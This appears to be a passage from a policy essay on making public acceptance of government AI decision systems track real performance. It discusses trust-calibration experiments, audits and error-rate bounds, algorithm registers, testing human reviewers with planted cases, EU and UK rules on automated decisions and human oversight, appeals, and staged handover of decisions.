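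Experiments can also test why people want a say. Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale had participants earn money and pay 30% of it in tax to organisations on a list of ten. Participants would pay for more influence over which organisations received the tax, and they complied better when they had it. But most expected others to favour organisations they themselves found acceptable, and the researchers concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to steer the money. So low ratings of AI on citizen influence, like those in the EU budget experiment, may not show that people value participation for its own sake. The finding doesn't refute Lazar, because taking a decision away from people could wrong them even if they cared only about the result.

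On all of these theories, a government needs some acceptance to function. Kirby notes that a government may need majority support to be stable even if its authority doesn't depend on that support. Stone and Mittelstadt add that public disapproval gives campaigners leverage, as it did over sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. Governments know that acceptance matters, and Engel expects them to use AI to manage how the public sees them, which would make approval less reliable as evidence of anything else.

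Rejection can also change how well a system works. Engel warns that citizens who dislike the use of their personal data may conceal it. If claimants who distrusted Y stopped reporting their moves and trips, Y would make more mistakes. By Raz's test, it could then lose the authority that its accuracy had given it.

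## Ways to make acceptance depend on evidence of alignment

If claimants reject an accurate system and start hiding information from it, they can make it worse. Agencies can reduce this risk by giving people cues that are hard to attach to a bad system. In the earlier example, a human signature raised acceptance by 0.3 and appeared on 90% of aligned systems and 40% of misaligned ones, so tracking was 0.15. Suppose that agencies published the result of an independent test instead, and that 90% of aligned systems passed it but only 10% of misaligned ones did. If a pass raised acceptance as much as a signature does, then

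tracking = 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24

But people would have to notice the test and care about it. If a pass raised acceptance by only 0.1, tracking would be 0.08, lower than with the signature.

### Telling people how well a system works

An agency could tell people how well its AI performs and where it fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 418 people in the UK, using an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with a score for how likely the mole was to be cancerous, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers measured trust calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's performance.

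Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples that the AI made with high confidence, a third saw examples made with low confidence, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could change the AI's prediction a lot.

Examples alone made little difference, whichever kind people saw. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the weakness significantly affected how well calibrated people's ratings of individual cases were on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. General trust in the AI did not differ once the researchers controlled for how trusting people had been beforehand.

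Participants also didn't become better calibrated as they saw more cases. But only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could see 15 predictions without learning whether any was right, which makes the result less discouraging. Similarly, a claimant can read a letter without learning how often the system makes mistakes.

The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the information the researchers gave them accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but part of the difference may be arithmetic. Someone who rates their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100 will look well calibrated if the AI got 70% of their cases right and badly calibrated if it got 50% right, even if they never noticed how accurate it was. The set of cases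 accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

An AI can also state how sure it is about each case. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, rain falls on about 80% of the days to which it gives an 80% chance of rain. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently on calibrated probabilities. In one experiment, 150 Americans each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, who could revise their decisions after seeing an AI's estimate of whether the borrower would repay. Participants learned the real outcome after every case.

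Calibration cut the average error in the stated probabilities from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 to less than 1 for loans. But people's decisions followed the calibrated predictions no more closely than the uncalibrated ones.

Their decisions changed when the researchers deliberately distorted the calibrated numbers. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the version that Nizri and colleagues used,

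perceived probability = p^0.71 ÷ (p^0.71 + (1 − p)^0.71)^(1/0.71)

By this formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. The researchers exaggerated the calibrated probabilities to cancel this effect, and people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely. People's stated trust hardly changed. They reported significantly less trust only in a version where the outcomes were random and unrelated to the predictions.

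That exception is encouraging because it shows that people can recognise a useless system when they see how its predictions turn out. They had less chance of noticing the difference between the calibrated and uncalibrated versions, since both were right about 80% of the time. The distorted numbers are more worrying. Following a prediction closely helps only if the prediction is good, and if an agency learned that people act more readily on "90%" than on a true 80%, it would have a reason to publish the larger number, whatever the agency's aims.

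Teaching people about AI in general may not help much. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or mediates disputes. People who believed that AI makes fair recommendations were more willing to accept its risks, but how much people said they knew about AI made no significant difference. A survey can't show what causes acceptance, and self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of real knowledge. Still, even a claimant who understands AI can't know how often HMRC's system is wrong unless somebody publishes the figure.

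### Audits and public registers

An auditor can find out what claimants can't, by picking decisions at random, collecting the facts and deciding each case again. In the earlier example, checking 100 refusals would turn up about 23 wrong ones under System X and 5 under System Y. Rarer faults require larger samples. If an auditor checks n decisions and finds no errors at all, then with 95% confidence

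true error rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

An audit that finds no mistakes in 100 decisions is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 3%, or nearly 3,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims. Random samples can also miss small groups. HMRC's system was especially likely to fail families who had come home by a different route. If they made up 1% of claimants, a random sample of 100 would include about one such family, so an auditor would need to sample them separately.

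An audit can reassure people without properly testing the system if the audited organisation controls it. Kieslich and colleagues note that the EU makes companies mainly responsible for assessing risks, and that common practice often requires only an audit by the company. A company that chooses the sample, the pass mark and whether to publish the results can make almost any system pass.

So far, the public doesn't seem to find audits very reassuring. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, a yearly outside audit hardly changed legitimacy ratings. This is reasonable, because respondents learned that an audit took place but not what it found. A statement that auditors had found 5 wrong refusals in 100 would give people much more evidence to judge by.

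Public registers list the algorithms that agencies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, whose entries describe each system's purpose, data and human oversight. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems. Providers must also register some systems they have judged not to be high-risk, although amendments in 2026 reduced the information they have to give, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

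A register can be useful even if hardly anyone visits it. Few claimants are likely to look up a benefits system before they have trouble with it, and there is little evidence on who uses registers. But if an entry had disclosed that HMRC was matching benefit claims to travel records, one journalist or welfare charity could have asked how complete the records were and warned everyone else. An agency can also complete every field without publishing an error rate, then cite the entry as proof of its openness. It is better to judge a register by how often an entry has led someone to question a system and get it changed than by its number of visitors.

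### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Agencies can test their reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into the real ones. Airports test security screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags and records whether the screener notices. HMRC could take the files of families it knows never left the country, attach a recommendation to suspend their payments, and see whether caseworkers object. It would remove those files before sending any letters.

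HMRC would also have to plant correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error. A test with 200 planted cases would distinguish the two hypothetical reviewers described earlier, who had the same override rate.

| | Reviewer who can spot errors | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong recommendations overturned, out of 100 | 60 | 8 |
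| Planted right recommendations overturned, out of 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Errors after review, if 10% of real recommendations are wrong | 5.8% | 16% |

With 100 planted errors, the estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish careful review from guesswork.

A recruitment study by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, shows why such tests are needed. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their software only supported decisions by people, but that it was often deciding alone. In one case study, a manager saw applicants marked green, amber or red. Although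 trained to review everyone, the manager concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them.

A single catch rate could hide this problem, because the manager did consider some applicants. Any good applicants whom the software wrongly marked red would be among those the manager barely looked at. To find out whether the review protects them, the employer would have to plant strong applications with red scores.

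Nobody seems to have tested how the public would react to a published catch rate. Waldman and Martin's survey on government programs mentioned an overseer, but not how many errors the overseer caught. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". That view would be harder to hold if the agency had to disclose that its reviewers caught 8 of 100 planted errors.

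An agency could improve its figure by planting obvious errors, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted files. An outside body could make both harder by choosing the cases itself, preferably from real mistakes that appeals or audits had uncovered.

### What the law requires of human oversight

The main European and British rules on automated decisions differ in how much they require of the human involved, but none of them sets a minimum catch rate.

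Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring effective oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

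Most of these duties concern whether people can oversee the system, not whether they do it well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) shows how easily Article 14 could become a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer had training and whether there is a stop button. It warns that such a list may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. An agency could tick every item and still have a caseworker who spends ten seconds on each file before approving it.

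Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between a system's providers and its users. This division matters because a software company can warn caseworkers about the bias but can't give them more time for each file.

Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, late technical standards and delays in setting up national regulators made compliance harder than expected. By October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had come out, on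 quality management. The regulation also relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support staff learning.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes this as a prohibition with limited exceptions and says the European Commission proposed to loosen it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed change.

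The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to give organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Adding a nominal reviewer may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22, but the article doesn't require reviewers to find a system's mistakes.

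The UK has replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The law firm Pinsent Masons says organisations can now make such decisions in many circumstances if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter restrictions.

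The ICO considers human involvement meaningful only if the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A ten-second glance would probably fail this test, so the mother whose child benefit was suspended would be entitled to the safeguards. But an organisation whose review is meaningful doesn't have to provide them. This gives agencies a reason to overstate how carefully their staff read each file, and most of the employers in the ICO's study believed their review was good enough.

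The standard could also change. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance from March that will inform a statutory code. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it.

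### Appeals that correct more than one case

A right to contest a decision helps people who use it, and the evidence from their cases can help others too. In the earlier example, 60 families were still wrongly suspended after the appeals, even when families knew the reason for the decision. Suppose the successful appeals showed that one ferry company's records of return journeys were missing, and that 45 of these 60 families had used that company. If HMRC searched its files for the same gap, it could restore payments to all 45 without waiting for them to appeal.

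Under Robodebt, Centrelink kept sending debt demands after a tribunal ruled against income averaging in an unpublished decision. The scheme would have been harder to continue if the tribunal had published the ruling and the agency had been required to say publicly whether the same reasoning applied to other debts. This argument rests on one scandal, and there is little experimental evidence on whether publishing appeal results improves decisions or changes what the public accepts.

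Publishing only the success rate of appeals could mislead people. If 5% succeed, the agency may be making good decisions or the panel may be rejecting valid appeals. An outside body could check by sending the panel test appeals whose correct outcomes are known. Agencies can also keep the rate low by settling strong cases before a hearing, so they should publish settlements too.

An agency shouldn't train its AI only on successful appeals. Almost nobody appeals against a payment they weren't entitled to, so the training data would contain many wrongful refusals and very few wrongful payments. The AI could learn to refuse fewer people without getting any better at telling who is eligible, and move from something like System Y towards System X. Adding a random sample of checked payments to the training data would reduce this bias.

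### Handing over decisions in stages

All these checks are more useful if a bad result can stop the system. HMRC could let an AI that passed a test decide one simple kind of claim for a year, with that authority ending automatically unless the AI passed again. Suppose the test allowed at most 50 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen claims. A system with Y's 3% error rate would almost always pass, and one with X's 13% error rate would almost always fail. HMRC would also need to set separate limits for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, and to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

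An expiry date would let HMRC take more risks with a promising system, because it could reverse a mistake sooner. But this works only if somebody can take over when the AI's authority expires. To keep the 400 caseworkers it needed in the earlier example, HMRC would have to hire about 40 a year.

Those caseworkers would also need practice. HMRC could give them a random share of claims to decide without seeing the AI's answer. With 100,000 claims a year, a 5% share would give each of the 400 caseworkers only about 12 claims, which is probably too few to keep up their skills, while a 20% share would give them 50 each. HMRC could also use these decisions to check whether the AI was still doing better than people. But it would have to keep paying 400 people after automating most of their work, and a government that bought the AI to save money may prefer to take the risk.

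The case for handing over decisions in stages rests mainly on argument, because researchers have not compared agencies that do this with agencies that don't. Some evidence suggests that the public would support keeping the ability to reverse the handover. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust in government fell when people read that a tax authority could no longer work without its AI.

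The delays to the AI Act show how such a scheme could fail. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems. An expiry date should instead end the AI's authority to decide if the test isn't ready. Even then, officials with a backlog of claims would be tempted to extend the date or lower the pass mark to whatever the current system had scored. HMRC could make this harder to do quietly by publishing the pass mark before the test and requiring a vote in Parliament for any extension.

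### Whether anyone can measure alignment well enough

Sceptics can object that all of these approaches need a measure of alignment good enough to show the public, and that nobody has one. The melanoma study by Ventura and colleagues gives this objection some support. They compared people's trust in individual predictions with six benchmarks of the AI's performance. In all five groups, average trust was close to the AI's accuracy on the cases participants saw, but it differed significantly from the other benchmarks, such as the share of melanoma warnings that were correct. So the same people could look well or badly calibrated depending on the benchmark, even though every mole had a known diagnosis.

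Public decisions are often harder to score. Kieslich and colleagues point out that counting an AI's errors is much easier than assessing its risks to fundamental rights, and that risk management concentrates on what people can count. Published figures could make this worse. If HMRC reported only wrongful suspensions, managers would work on reducing those and might ignore how long families wait for an answer or how officials treat them on the phone. Even perfect data would not settle some disagreements, such as whether wrongly refusing one eligible person is worse than wrongly paying eight others.

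The best reply is that people can judge whether a system should make a particular decision without measuring everything about it. An auditor can find out whether a family has left the country, and people can choose between X and Y without settling the eight-to-one question.

Failing a narrow test is also more informative than passing one. A system that stops payments to a tenth of the families who never left is failing them and the public, even if it does everything else well. A system that passes may still be unfair in ways the test didn't cover. An agency should therefore publish what it measured, for example that the system wrongly refused 13 of 1,000 eligible claimants. It shouldn't publish a certificate that its AI is "aligned" or "trustworthy", because people could easily read as much into that as they now read into a signature.

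Passing a test justifies giving an AI only the kind of decision that was tested. If an AI reliably works out which families have emigrated, HMRC has good evidence for letting it check travel records. HMRC doesn't have such evidence for letting the AI decide how long a family can be abroad before losing its benefit, because an auditor can't look up the right answer to that question.
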